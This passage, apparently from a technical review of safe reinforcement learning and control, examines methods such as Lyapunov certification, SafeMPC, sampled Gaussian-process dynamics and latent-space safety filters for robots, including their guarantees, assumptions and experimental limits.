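Step 3 is more lenient because an exploratory action is allowed to raise W. If c is 1 m and the car is 0.5 m from the centre, the car can try any steering command that leaves it within 1 m of the centre in the worst case. The policy can bring it back from there. If exploratory actions could not raise W, the system could only measure actions that its policy already takes.

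The initial policy can come from the physics model, since most such models are accurate near the resting point. The Lyapunov function W can come from the physics or from reinforcement learning, because the total future cost under a policy is a Lyapunov function if every state away from the resting point has a positive running cost.

### Checking a continuous space on a grid

The algorithm can't test infinitely many states, so it tests a grid of them and adds a safety margin. Let L bound how quickly the one-step change in W can vary between states, and let τ be the greatest distance from any state to the nearest grid point. If W falls by more than Lτ at every grid point where W is below c, it also falls at the states in between.

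For the car in its lane, suppose L is 2 and τ is 5 cm. W must then fall by more than 10 cm at each grid point. The guaranteed fall is 0.5x − 0.4x², which exceeds 10 cm only between 0.25 m and 1 m from the centre, so the grid reduces the largest safe level from 1.25 m to 1 m. A car 10 cm from the centre can't move 10 cm closer in a step that only halves its distance, so the grid also leaves a gap in the middle that the initial safe set has to cover.

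With τ at 1 cm, the range widens to between 4 cm and 1.21 m. A finer grid therefore enlarges the certified set without new data, but only up to the 1.25 m that the error bound allows. As with reachability grids, the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Berkenkamp and colleagues point out that this check doesn't have to run in real time, because the system can keep using the last certified policy for as long as necessary.

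### What the theorem guarantees

The 2017 theorem makes the same assumptions as Chowdhury and Gopalan's bound about the model error's norm and the measurement noise. It also needs a Lyapunov function, a safe initial policy, and known limits on how quickly the dynamics and the policy vary. With probability at least 1 − δ, every certified level set then lies inside the true region of attraction, and no exploratory action takes the system out of that region.

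The theorem also guarantees exploration. After a finite number of measurements, the algorithm has certified at least as much as a hypothetical algorithm that starts from the same initial safe set and is given the effect of every action inside its current safe set to within ε. The proof allows for the safe set growing by only one grid entry at a time, so the number of measurements it requires increases with both 1/ε² and the number of entries the hypothetical algorithm could certify.

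The exploration proof assumes the system can reach any state in the certified set, but a real machine may have no safe route to some of them. As and colleagues object that the method needs a simulator that can start from any chosen state, so it doesn't suit ordinary reinforcement learning on a running machine. The exact policy update is also too hard to compute, so Berkenkamp and colleagues use an approximation that keeps the safety guarantee but loses the exploration guarantee.

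### The pendulum experiments

Both papers test their method on a simulated pendulum that a weak motor has to balance upright. In the 2016 version, the pendulum weighs 0.15 kg and the motor can't recover it from a tilt of more than 30 degrees. The physics model is linear, ignores friction and makes the pendulum 0.05 kg too light. The initial safe set contains tilts of up to 5 degrees and speeds of up to 10 degrees per second.

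The safe set computed from the physics model alone included states from which the real pendulum would fall. After 100 measurements, the learned set was much larger than the initial one and lay inside the true region of attraction. It was still smaller than that region, partly because of the margin for the grid.

In the 2017 test, the policy was a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units each. After 50 measurements, the certified region was much larger than the initial one and still inside the true region. The new policy balanced the pendulum much better than the initial one, and the pendulum never fell during learning.

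However, both experiments set the confidence multiplier to 2 instead of using the theorem's value. Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledge that this gives a high probability of a correct answer at each state, but not at all states simultaneously, so the safety theorem doesn't cover these runs. The experiments show only that the method can work on a system with two state variables.

### Planning a way back

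The Lyapunov method certifies a whole region before the system may enter it. In *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (2018), Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues let the system leave its certified region if it has a safe plan for coming back. Their algorithm, SafeMPC, uses model predictive control, in which the controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first action and then plans again.

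SafeMPC needs a known safe region and a backup controller that keeps the system there. For a car, the region might be the middle of the lane at low speed. Each plan must avoid the failure set and end in the safe region. If the controller can't find a new plan at the next step, it continues with the old one and switches to the backup controller when that plan ends. A safe way back always exists, by the same kind of induction that proves a safety filter works.

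The plan must hold for every model in the error bound, so SafeMPC predicts a set of possible states at each step. It encloses each set in an ellipsoid, because computers can stretch, rotate and add ellipsoids cheaply. The sequence of ellipsoids forms a tube around the planned path. In one dimension, and leaving out a term for the curvature of the physics model, the radius r of the tube grows roughly as

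r′ = L r + βσ

where r′ is the next radius and L now limits how much the dynamics can magnify a difference between two states. If L is 1.5 and βσ is 0.1 m, the radius is 0.1 m after one step, 0.8 m after four and 1.3 m after five. After fourteen steps, it is 58 m.

Much of this growth comes from treating the plan as a fixed list of actions. A real controller would correct deviations as they arise, so SafeMPC plans with feedback rules that steer the system back towards the centre of the tube. If feedback cut L to 0.5, the radius in this example would never exceed 0.2 m.

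Koller and colleagues prove that, under a uniform error bound, a system that starts in the safe region and uses SafeMPC avoids failure for all time with probability at least 1 − δ. Unlike the Lyapunov method, SafeMPC needs no grid over the state space. It can also plan a second, longer path for performance that shares its first action with the safe path, so the system can pursue its task and still be able to return to safety.

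In a simulated pendulum test, the researchers started SafeMPC with 25 measurements and had it seek out the most informative states. With one-step plans, it could go only one step outside the safe region and soon stopped gaining new information. Four-step plans gave the best results. With five steps, the tube grew so wide by the end that few plans were guaranteed to return to the safe region, and exploration slowed. The best length depends on how much the system has learned, so the researchers suggest lengthening the plans as data accumulate.

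The experiment again used a multiplier of 2. For the safe region, the researchers used a conservative approximation of the backup controller's true region of attraction, which engineers wouldn't know for a real machine. They say such regions are hard to find in general, and suggest that methods like the Lyapunov one might provide them.

### Sampling whole models

SafeMPC's tubes are wider than necessary because they are computed from the worst error at each step separately, so the assumed error can change direction from one step to the next. The real error is a fixed function of state and action. If the model overestimates the steering at one state, it will overestimate it by the same amount whenever the car returns there and takes the same action, and by a similar amount at neighbouring states.

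*Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by drawing complete functions from the Gaussian process. Each sampled function is one possible version of the dynamics, and its errors are consistent over the whole path. The controller simulates the same actions under every sample and accepts the plan only if all the resulting paths are safe.

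The difficulty is that none of the samples may resemble the real system. Prajapat and colleagues calculate how many samples are needed for at least one to be within ε of the true function everywhere, with probability at least 1 − δ:

N ≥ ln(δ/2) / ln(1 − p), where p = exp(−(C + φ(ε)))

Here p is a lower bound on the probability that a single sample is close enough. The constant C, computed from the data and the norm bound B, limits the distance in norm between the true dynamics and the model's mean. The function φ(ε) describes how rarely a random function from the prior stays within ε of the prior mean. The probability that none of the N samples is close enough is at most (1 − p)ᴺ, which the formula keeps below δ/2. The other half of δ covers the chance that C is too small.

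For δ = 0.001, the formula requires 73 samples if p is 10% and about 7,600 if p is 0.1%, and p can be far smaller. For a Matérn kernel, Prajapat and colleagues derive a growth rate for N that is exponential in a power of 1/ε, and that power increases with the number of inputs. For the squared exponential kernel, N grows more slowly but still faster than any fixed power of 1/ε.

Like the earlier frequentist bounds, this guarantee doesn't assume that the true dynamics came from the Gaussian process. The random draws are used only to cover the possible dynamics.

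The controller puts a small ball around each simulated path to allow for ε and bounded noise. The balls grow from step to step, but they start from this small remainder instead of the full uncertainty. As the system moves, the controller discards samples whose predictions are too inaccurate. This rule provably never discards the sample close to the truth. If the controller has a valid plan at the start and a suitable safe region to end in, it keeps finding valid plans and satisfies the constraints for all time with probability at least 1 − δ.

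Prajapat and colleagues compared their sampling-based sets with SafeMPC's tubes in a simulated emergency lane change. The model had 45 noise-free measurements, and the manoeuvre lasted 51 steps of 60 milliseconds. SafeMPC's tube became extremely wide within 14 steps, after which the ellipsoids were too large to compute. The sampling method covered all 51 steps whether it used 200, 20,000 or 20 million samples. The predicted sets became tighter as the number of samples rose, and with enough samples the sets fitted inside the track. However, the researchers had computed the steering commands from the true dynamics, so the experiment tested the predictions but not the controller.

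In a simulated test, the controller brought a pendulum upright without exceeding the speed limit, and 70 samples were enough for a stated probability of 99.9%. Each planning calculation took about 105 milliseconds, even with a powerful graphics card, while the simulated controller acted every 15 milliseconds. The method would therefore be about seven times too slow to control a real pendulum with the same time step on that hardware. The sample counts also relied on an estimate of φ(ε) from simulated draws, so the stated probabilities depend on the accuracy of that estimate.

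This controller rules out wrong models but doesn't seek informative data. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) adds a way to do so. The system follows a policy that is safe under every plausible model, and uses one optimistic model to plan a visit to an uncertain state. It then either reaches that state and takes a useful measurement, or ends up somewhere else, which reveals an error in the optimistic model.

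### Ensembles and learned world models

ActSafe, an algorithm by As and colleagues, combines this mixture of caution and optimism with reinforcement learning. It learns in episodes of T steps and considers only policies whose expected cost stays within a limit d under every plausible model. Among these, it runs the policy that could visit the most uncertain states, then updates the model. After a set number of episodes, it stops exploring and maximises the task's reward.

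Limiting expected cost is a weaker requirement than avoiding a failure set. If each collision has a cost of 1 and the limit d is 0.1, a policy that crashes in one episode out of ten is within the limit. ActSafe proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy in every episode has expected cost at most d, but the system can still crash in an episode whose policy meets this limit.

The proof assumes Gaussian process dynamics with a bounded norm, normally distributed noise and at least one initial policy that meets the cost limit. Under these assumptions, ActSafe also needs only a finite number of episodes to find a policy whose reward is within ε of the best in the safe set it can reach. But the number of episodes in the theorem grows at least as fast as the sixth power of the episode length, so the theorem is little help in estimating how long learning takes in practice.

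With Gaussian process models, ActSafe incurred no safety penalties while exploring a simulated pendulum and a pole on a cart. A version that ignored model uncertainty did incur penalties. ActSafe's caution lowered its final reward compared with that version.

For tasks with camera images, As and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of learned world models and treated only the ensemble's members as plausible models. They describe this version as a heuristic use of their ideas. The theorem doesn't cover it, because nothing ensures that the true dynamics resemble any member of the ensemble. In simulated robot navigation tasks, this version sometimes broke the cost limit, but far less than earlier methods did. It also solved tasks with rare rewards where an algorithm that only maximized reward did much worse.

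Before these image-based tests, every algorithm collected data for 200,000 steps with no penalty for unsafe behaviour. These steps made up less than 5% of the total data, and As and colleagues defend them as a realistic stand-in for supervised data collection. But the tests begin after the period when a system with an untrained model would be most dangerous.

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) aims to bring the practical algorithm closer to the theory. It argues that methods like ActSafe, whose first author also worked on this paper, lose their guarantees because they approximate the worst plausible model with a heuristic. Its algorithm, SBSRL, samples a finite number of models and requires the policy to meet the cost limit under each one. SBSRL also sets a minimum for how much information a policy should collect. It runs the policy with the highest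 reward if that policy would meet the minimum, and otherwise looks for a more informative one.

They prove safety with Gaussian process models, again in terms of expected cost. The required number of samples comes from a formula like Prajapat and colleagues', in which the closeness probability is exp(−n(B²/2 + φ)) for n state variables. With 12 state variables, B = 2 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives a minimum of 79 billion samples even if φ is zero. With B = 0.5, that minimum is 12. The guarantee is therefore practical only if the engineers start with a good model and can prove it is good.

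Vignola and colleagues call their bound conservative and report that far fewer samples than it requires gave safe policies in practice. They also report safe learning with neural ensembles in simulation and on a real robot, but their proof doesn't extend to the ensembles.

### Where exploration stops

Even a perfect exploration algorithm can't find every safe behaviour, because unsafe behaviours separate some safe ones from those it starts with. Suppose a stunt car approaches a ditch. At low speed it can stop in time, at very high speed it can jump across, and at any speed in between it falls in. An algorithm that raises the speed gradually will learn to stop from higher and higher speeds but never try the jump. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* notes that the full set of safe policies is generally disconnected in this way. Its exploration result covers only the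 part connected to the starting policies.

The choice of Lyapunov function W imposes another limit. In the lane example, every level set extends equally far to the left and right of the centre. If the steering policy can recover from 3 m on the left but only 1 m on the right, the largest level set stops at 1 m on both sides. More data can't change this, so the engineers would need a different W.

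An initial safe set can also be too small to grow. Suppose the engineers know only that their policy works within 5 cm of the centre, and they use the grid with τ = 5 cm, so its points are 10 cm apart. At the first point outside the initial set, 10 cm from the centre, even a perfect model predicts that W falls by only 5 cm. The test requires a fall of more than 10 cm, so the certified set never expands. The exploration theorem still holds, because the imaginary competitor cannot expand its set either. A finer grid solves the problem in this case. But if measurements inside the initial set cannot sufficiently reduce the model's uncertainty just outside it, the engineers need a better starting policy or stronger assumptions about the dynamics.

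All these methods therefore depend on safety knowledge that did not come from safe exploration. As and colleagues suggest getting the initial policies from a simulator or from recorded demonstrations. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) describes how to build a cautious policy from recorded data by learning a model and penalising the policy for straying from the situations in the data. But a policy that is safe in a simulator is safe on the real machine only if someone has a valid limit on how much the two differ. Vignola and colleagues express that limit as the norm bound B. Fiedler and colleagues found that engineers can't yet derive B reliably from what they normally know.

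## Can these filters be computed for high-dimensional systems and world models?

Grid-based reachability stores a value of V for every combination of the state variables. With 100 grid points per variable, a system with three variables needs a million values, and one with six needs a trillion, which take up 4 terabytes at 4 bytes each. This exponential growth is called the curse of dimensionality, and it already rules out a grid over the 12 variables of a quadrotor's full state.

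A robot that works from camera images doesn't have a short list of state variables. Its world model compresses each image into a list of numbers, the latent state, and predicts how those numbers change under the robot's actions. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) built a safety filter on a latent state of 544 numbers. A grid with only two points for each number would have about 10¹⁶⁴ points.

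Gaussian processes have a similar problem with data. If the dynamics vary over a length-scale that is a tenth of each variable's range, spacing measurements one length-scale apart takes about 1,000 measurements for three variables and a million for six. Exact regression needs a table of kernel values for every pair of measurements. At 8 bytes per value, the table takes up 8 megabytes for three variables and 8 terabytes for six. Approximations need less memory, but the error bounds described earlier are for exact regression.

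Errors also compound over time, as they did in SafeMPC's tubes, because a world model predicts several steps ahead by taking its own predictions as inputs. If every step adds an error of one unit and magnifies earlier errors by 10%, the total can reach 98 units after 25 steps.

### Neural network dynamics in four dimensions

For small systems, engineers can still combine a neural network model with ordinary reachability analysis. In *Providing Safety Assurances for Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, Wang and colleagues train five networks and use their average as the model. They set the error bound at three standard deviations on either side of the average, separately for the drift and for the effect of each action.

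The opponent in the Isaacs equation can therefore make an action weaker or stronger than predicted, so the fallback policy applies an action at full strength only in a direction that raises V even under the worst error. If neither direction is certain to raise V, it leaves that action at zero.

Wang and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated pendulum, with 300 training samples and a horizon of 0.7 seconds. The computed safe set lay inside the true one. When they ignored the ensemble's disagreement and used only its average, the computed set included states from which the pendulum would fail. They also tried split conformal prediction with 5,000 held-out samples. The resulting safe set was empty because this version used the same error width at every state, and the states with the largest errors made that width too large.

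They then computed a safe set for a small wheeled robot that carried a payload and had to stay inside a rectangle. Its four state variables were two position coordinates, heading and turning rate. The training data came from 120 random drives of about five seconds each. With the fallback policy based on the average model, the robot left the rectangle from both starting states, but with the robust policy it stayed inside from two nearby states.

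Four runs are too few to establish a failure rate, and no theorem supports the multiplier of 3. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds may not reflect the real errors, and that the method doesn't scale well to more variables.

### Training a network to satisfy the equation

DeepReach, which Bansal and Tomlin introduced in 2020, replaces the grid with a neural network that takes a state and a horizon and outputs V. The exact V makes the right-hand side of the Hamilton-Jacobi variational inequality zero everywhere. Training computes the same expression for the network's V at many randomly chosen states and horizons, and adjusts the network's weights to bring the result, called the residual, closer to zero.

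For example, suppose the network's long-horizon value for the car with exact brakes is the distance minus v²/10, but the correct value is the distance minus v²/8. At 8 m/s, the shrinking distance lowers the network's value by 8 m each second, while full braking raises it by only 6.4 m. The residual is −1.6 m/s, so training changes the network at that state.

DeepReach's memory use depends on the size of its network, not on the number of grid points. It still needs a formula for the dynamics, but the formula can include an error bound. Wang and colleagues suggest using learning-based tools of this kind to extend their method.

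However, a small average residual doesn't guarantee an accurate V at every state. The network may be badly wrong in a narrow region that the random samples rarely reach, or it may smooth over a corner in V, such as the one where swerving left and swerving right are equally good. Small errors can also accumulate. If the network's rate of change is wrong by 0.1 m/s throughout a ten-second horizon, V is wrong by 1 m.

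### The discounted safety Bellman equation

Reinforcement learning doesn't need a formula for the dynamics, only examples of how states change under actions. In discrete time, V satisfies

V(x) = min{ l(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) }

but so do other functions. A constant lower than every margin satisfies the equation too, so an algorithm that repeatedly applies it can settle on a wrong answer. Fisac and other colleagues proposed a discounted version in 2019:

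V(x) = (1 − γ) l(x) + γ min{ l(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) }

Here γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, unrelated to the information gain in the error bounds. If the algorithm updates every state exactly, each round multiplies the largest error in V by at most γ, so the values converge to the same solution from any starting guess. With γ = 0.99, an error of 10 m falls below 1 mm after 1,000 rounds.

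The discounted solution is too optimistic because it mixes in the current margin, which is never lower than the true V. Suppose the car with exact brakes is 7.6 m from the wall at 8 m/s. It needs 8 m to stop, so V is −0.4 m. With ten steps a second and γ = 0.99, discounting adds about 0.55 m, so the car appears safe with 15 cm to spare. With γ = 0.999, discounting adds only 6 cm, but 1,000 rounds remove only 63% of the initial error. Engineers can raise γ towards 1 during training, or make the filter intervene at a threshold above zero.

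In high-dimensional problems, the algorithm usually trains two networks, a critic and an actor. The critic estimates Q(x, u), the value of taking action u in state x and avoiding failure as well as possible afterwards. The actor learns the action with the highest Q and serves as the fallback policy. The convergence proof doesn't apply to these networks, because training them on some states changes their outputs at others.

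In a 2024 survey, Ganai and colleagues list the largest system on which each of 14 reachability methods has published results. Several learning-based methods handle between 17 and 112 state variables, and one takes camera images as input. But none of the listed methods with more than ten variables allows for worst-case disturbances; they assume deterministic dynamics, random disturbances or randomly varied surroundings. By then, researchers had therefore scaled up reachability largely by giving up the worst-case error bound.

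### Checks after training

Engineers can partly make up for this by testing the trained networks. They draw N random states, run the fallback policy from each and record which runs fail. They then raise the filter's threshold to the highest V the network gave any state whose run failed. By the ranking argument from split conformal prediction, the probability that the next random state is above the threshold and still leads to failure is at most 1/(N + 1). This bound holds however the engineers trained the network, and with 999 tests it is 1 in 1,000.

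Like other conformal bounds, this guarantee holds only on average over the sampled states. But a filter lets the system approach the edge of the safe set, where errors in V matter most. A single failing state with a very high V can also raise the threshold so far that the filter allows almost nothing.

The result also depends on where the tests take place. Tests in a simulator cover only the errors that the simulator includes. Tests in a world model can reveal mistakes in V but not in the world model. Tests on the real robot can reveal both kinds of mistake, but the robot actually fails each time a test does.

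### Filtering in latent space

Nakamura and colleagues built a four-part filter for failures that are easy to see but hard to define with equations, such as spilling the contents of a bag.

The first is an encoder, which turns camera images and the robot's joint or gripper readings into a latent state z. The second is a failure classifier, which replaces the hand-written margin function. People label images as failed or not, and the classifier learns a margin l(z) that is positive for safe images and negative for failed ones. Training penalises it by

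max(0, m − l(z)) for a safe image, and max(0, m + l(z)) for a failed one

where m is a small positive number. Without m, the classifier could avoid every penalty by giving all images a margin of zero.

The third part is the safety value function, which reinforcement learning computes inside the world model. The software encodes a real image from the dataset and tries out actions, and the world model predicts the results. A critic and an actor learn from these imagined runs using the discounted equation, with z in place of x. In a simulated driving task, the researchers stopped each run after 25 steps to keep the predictions from drifting too far from the training data. The robot doesn't need to fail again during this stage, but the world model's training data must already include some failures for it to predict them.

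The fourth part is the override. It is the same switch as in the car example, but it tests V at the latent state the world model predicts and uses a threshold ε instead of zero. The researchers set ε to 0.4 and 0.3 in their manipulation tests to allow for numerical errors and delays.

These thresholds don't come from an error bound. The method takes the average over the world model's predictions, whereas the Isaacs equation takes the worst next state. Nakamura and colleagues mention that one could use the worst of several predictions instead, but even that would cover only errors within the range of the model's predictions.

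### Tests with a car, blocks and an open bag

The driving task had an exact solution to compare against. A simulated car moved at 1 m/s and had to steer around a circular obstacle. Its true state had only three variables, but the filter received a small image and the car's heading. The world model learned from 2,000 random drives.

The filter wrongly classified 0.3% of states as safe and 2.1% as unsafe. A second filter, trained by reinforcement learning on the true state and dynamics, wrongly classified 1.1% as safe and 0.8% as unsafe. The researchers then started the car in 250 states from which the exact controller could avoid the obstacle. The image-based fallback policy succeeded from 240 of them and the second filter's policy from 246, so learning from images reduced the success rate only slightly here.

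In another version of the test, the training data contained no right turns. The filter then classified states as unsafe if the car could escape only by turning right. That mistake made the filter too cautious, but a gap in the data could also cause it to miss a danger.

The second simulation had a robot arm lift a green block from between two red ones. The arm was allowed to touch and tilt the red blocks but not to knock them over. In one run, the classifier detected a failure only at step 28, after the blocks had fallen. V was already negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip. The filter had therefore learned to recognise states in which failure had not yet happened but was unavoidable.

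Over 50 trials, the unfiltered policy knocked over a block in 36%. With the filter, blocks fell in 20% of trials and the other 80% succeeded. The researchers compared the filter with a method that estimates the risk of failure and overrides actions above a risk limit. With a limit of 0.1, blocks fell in 28% of trials. With a limit of 0.05, they fell in 22%, and the robot left the task unfinished in another 70%.

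The hardware test used a robot arm and an open bag of Skittles. The training data consisted of 1,000 runs with random actions, 150 demonstrations without a spill and 150 with one. Each latent state had 98,304 numbers (256 × 384). The researchers deliberately trained one task policy on unsafe grasps, with the bag secretly sealed during the demonstrations. This policy spilled in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 with it, and three of those 4 spills were a single Skittle each. The same filter didn't noticeably interfere with a well-trained policy, which spilled one Skittle in 15 runs with or without it.

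The filter also prevented spills when the researchers changed the colour of the Skittles bag or covered the table with a black cloth. It failed with two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the encoder recognised the bags as similar, but the world model had not learned how the stiffer ones move. Later filters are designed to detect and avoid unfamiliar situations like this.

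The tests show that reachability can work with failures nobody can write down as a formula. One block trial in five and about one bag run in four still failed, so the tests don't support a claim of near-certain safety. Nakamura and colleagues say their implementation has no formal assurance, because the world model, the classifier and V can all be wrong. Nobody has yet worked out how errors in one of these parts affect the others.

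### Latent control barrier functions

The latent filter switches abruptly between the task policy and the fallback policy, which can stop a robot from finishing its task. A control barrier function would allow smaller corrections, and V can in principle serve as one. However, *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) identifies two reasons why the original latent filter's V works poorly as one.

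The first is the classifier, which learns from yes-or-no labels and so tends to give nearly the same high margin to every safe image, then drop suddenly at failure. For the car, this would be like a margin of +1 at both 8 m and 80 m from the wall, and −1 beyond it. V then has the same sudden drop, so many actions look equally safe until just before failure.

Nakamura and colleagues prove a limit on how steep the discounted V can be:

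steepest slope of V ≤ steepest slope of l × max{ 1, (1 − γ)/(1 − γL) }

Here L limits how much one step can magnify a difference between two states. The theorem requires γL to be below 1, so with γ = 0.99 it doesn't apply if one step can magnify differences by more than about 1%. When it applies, the theorem shows that a smooth margin function is enough for a smooth V, because it gives an upper limit on the slope of V. The researchers conclude that a smooth V requires a smooth margin, but their evidence that a steep margin causes trouble comes from their experiments, not the theorem.

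The second problem is that the original method trains the critic on actions chosen by the fallback policy, which may never grasp the bag. A barrier filter has to compare actions close to those of the task policy, and few of these are in the critic's training data.

The new method, LatentCBF, changes how both the margin and the critic are trained. To smooth the margin, it picks random points on straight lines between safe and failed latent states and penalises the classifier if its slope there differs from a chosen value, which needs no extra labels. To improve the critic, it generates half of the imagined runs with the task policy and half with the fallback policy.

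At each step, the filter then considers actions whose Q is at least a fixed fraction of the safest action's Q (after subtracting a small safety allowance from both) and looks for the one closest to the task policy's proposal. In the hardware tests, this fraction was 85% or 92.5%. The problem isn't a quadratic program, so the filter samples thousands of actions and picks the best one that passes. If none passes, it uses the fallback policy. Checking 7,600 actions took about 10 milliseconds, because the critic scores them directly. Predicting each action's result with the world model before scoring it used up the graphics card's 48 gigabytes of memory at 50 actions.

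In a simulated driving test with two obstacles, the smoother training cut the largest one-step change in the margin by 86%. The new filter's corrections averaged 1.1, 45% smaller than the 2.0 average for a switching filter using the same V. But smoothing had raised the switching filter's average from 1.5, and the new filter's corrections were about 27% smaller than that. The corrections varied widely, with standard deviations of about 1.

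The hardware results were clearer. The researchers tested a task policy on the open bag 20 times from each of three starting positions.

| Filter | Spilled | Stalled without spilling | Lifted the bag safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching filter | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier filter without smoothing | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| LatentCBF | 0% | 20% | 80% |

All three filters prevented every spill, so LatentCBF's advantage was in finishing the task. Its remaining stalls came from one starting position, where the corrections sometimes led the task policy into situations it had not been trained on. The mixed data proved useful in a separate test, where the robot replayed a fixed unsafe lift and the version without that data spilled in 20% of trials.

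The absence of spills in 60 trials is encouraging, but even if the trials were independent and typical of later use, it would show with 95% confidence only that the filter fails in less than about 5% of cases. Nakamura and colleagues again say that they can't give a formal guarantee because they rely on learned parts.

### Planning with calibrated prediction errors

Nath and colleagues' method works in latent space but restores an explicit error bound. It finds a safe plan from the current state instead of computing V for every state. It also keeps the latent state small. In their constrained tests, the latent state has 10 or 24 numbers, half describing the current image and half describing the change since the previous image.

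For latent state s and action u, the error set is

E(s, u) = { e : eᵀ Σ(s, u)⁻¹ e ≤ q }

where e is the difference between the next latent state and the prediction. This set is an ellipsoid whose shape comes from the matrix Σ and whose size comes from the conformal threshold q. To find q, the researchers calculate eᵀΣ⁻¹e for n held-out transitions and take the score at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ/T)⌉. This divides the total failure probability δ equally among the plan's T steps.

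A planning method called system level synthesis then chooses the path and the feedback rules together. It calculates how an error at each step would affect all later steps with feedback applied and adds up these effects to form a tube around the path. Suppose a gripper must stay below 9 cm, each prediction of its height can be wrong by 4 mm, and feedback halves any deviation at each step. After three steps, the tube extends 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 mm from the plan, so the planned height must be at most 8.3 cm.

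This calculation scales much better than a grid because its size grows with the square of the number of latent variables instead of exponentially. For ten steps and 24 latent variables, the tube requires 55 matrices of 24 × 24, or about 32,000 entries. But the Skittles filter's latent state has 98,304 variables, which would require over 500 billion entries for the same ten steps.

The planner also needs a way to detect failures. Nath and colleagues train a classifier on labelled images and calibrate its threshold on held-out failures, so that the classifier misses a new failure with at most a chosen probability. The whole tube must stay on the safe side of this threshold and inside the region that contains most of the calibration data.

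The planner was tested in three simulated tasks, with about 35 runs of each method per task. The table gives the percentage of runs that obeyed the safety limit.

| Task | Robust planner | Same planner without the tube | Latent reachability filter | No safety constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-joint arm avoiding certain joint angles | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Arm carrying a cube below 9 cm | 94% | 31% | 0% | 0% |
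| Two arms moving a rope over an obstacle | 100% | 69% | 37% | 54% |

The first two columns give the fairest comparison, because the planners differ mainly in whether they allow for prediction error. Allowing for it made a large difference with the cube and the rope, and the robust planner still reached the goal in 89% of rope runs, compared with 92% without the tube. The results for the latent reachability filter are harder to interpret, because Nath and colleagues built their own version on their much smaller latent states. With the rope, that version did worse than no filter.

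### What the planner's guarantee covers

By the theorem, the latent state stays in the tube for all T steps with probability at least 1 − δ if the exchangeability assumption described earlier holds. That assumption can fail because the planner chooses its own actions.

The calibration data make the assumption even less plausible. Nath and colleagues describe these data as held out, but report in their appendix that the data come from the same expert runs used to train the models. A model usually makes smaller errors on its training data than on new data, so any overlap could make q too small.

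The theorem also requires the tube to account for the error sets at the states the robot actually reaches, but the software computes them at the planned states. For the cube and the rope, Σ is the same everywhere, so the error sets match. For the two-joint arm, Σ varies, so meeting the requirement is an extra assumption. The tube also relies on a linear approximation of the world model around the plan, and its error sets have no separate term for the error in that approximation.

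The researchers set the conformal failure level to 0.1 for the two-joint arm and the cube, and 0.4 for the rope. If 0.4 is the total for a ten-step plan, the rope's latent state is guaranteed to stay in the tube with at least 60% probability. If 0.4 applies to each step, the failure levels for the ten steps add up to more than 100%, and the theorem guarantees nothing. The perfect safety record with the rope therefore reflects the planner's performance in this test more than the strength of its guarantee.

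Even a small δ would apply to only one plan. The robot replans after every action, and unlike SafeMPC, the planner doesn't require each plan to end in a region where a backup controller can keep the robot safe. The robot may therefore reach a state from which it can't find another safe plan. δ also doesn't include the classifier's chance of missing a failure, because the theorem covers only the tube.

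The robust planner is also too slow for real-time control at the speed of the recorded data. It took 0.65 seconds to plan each step of the rope task, while the recorded runs had 20 steps a second. Nath and colleagues moved a real rope with two robot arms, but in that test they ran the planner without the tube or the safety constraints.

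## Does a world model's uncertainty warn of the failures that matter?

A filter can use a model's uncertainty in two ways. In worst-case analysis, it checks whether any outcome the error bound allows leads to the failure set. The reachability, barrier function and planning methods in earlier sections work this way when they allow for model error. In novelty avoidance, the filter counts an unfamiliar situation as a failure, whatever would happen there.

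Suppose the car that is driving away from the wall comes to a gravel track, and its model has no data on gravel. Worst-case analysis lets the car continue, because no braking error can bring it back to the wall. Novelty avoidance stops the car, which might save the cyclist in the earlier example, whom the failure set left out. Novelty avoidance can protect against failures that nobody specified, as long as they raise the uncertainty signal, but it also stops the car on many gravel tracks that are harmless.

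### The worst plausible prediction

Worst-case analysis is hard to apply to a world model. A latent state has no physical units, so an engineer can't write down a bound such as ±2 m/s². Many points in latent space also correspond to no possible scene, so a search for the worst point near a prediction may find an impossible one and lead the filter to reject a safe action.

*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) addresses this with a method called LUCID. Its world model predicts a probability distribution over next latent states. The distribution already reflects hidden factors, such as oil on a spatula, that made the same action turn out differently in the training data. LUCID considers alternative distributions that differ from the predicted one by at most a calibrated amount, and excludes latent states that an out-of-distribution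 test classes as implausible. The fallback policy then learns against an opponent that picks the worst remaining distribution, as in the Isaacs equation.

One of their examples is a simulated car whose steering commands change sign at random, so it sometimes turns left instead of right. Turning right to avoid an obstacle is risky because the car may turn left into it. Driving straight past is safe because changing the sign of a zero steering command has no effect. But if the search could choose an implausible latent state, it might predict a swerve anyway, and the filter would reject the safe route.

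In tests with a robot arm, LUCID reduced the failure rate in safety filtering from 44% to 13%. However, the set of alternatives comes from the model's own predictions and the data used to calibrate them. If a hazard never appeared in those data, its effects may lie outside the set, and the out-of-distribution test might even exclude them as implausible.

### Counting unfamiliar transitions as failures

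*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) introduces UNISafe, a filter that, by contrast, counts unfamiliar predictions as failures. The paper illustrates the need for this with a simulated car that must avoid two regions, one of which it never entered in the training data. When the world model predicted a drive into that region, the predicted car jumped to a safe position outside it. A fallback policy trained on such predictions would learn that the region is harmless.

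UNISafe adds an ensemble of five or ten small networks to the basic latent safety filter. From a latent state z and an action u, each network predicts the mean and spread of the next latent state. The software then calculates how much the K predictions diverge:

J(z, u) = H(average of the K distributions) − average of H(each distribution)

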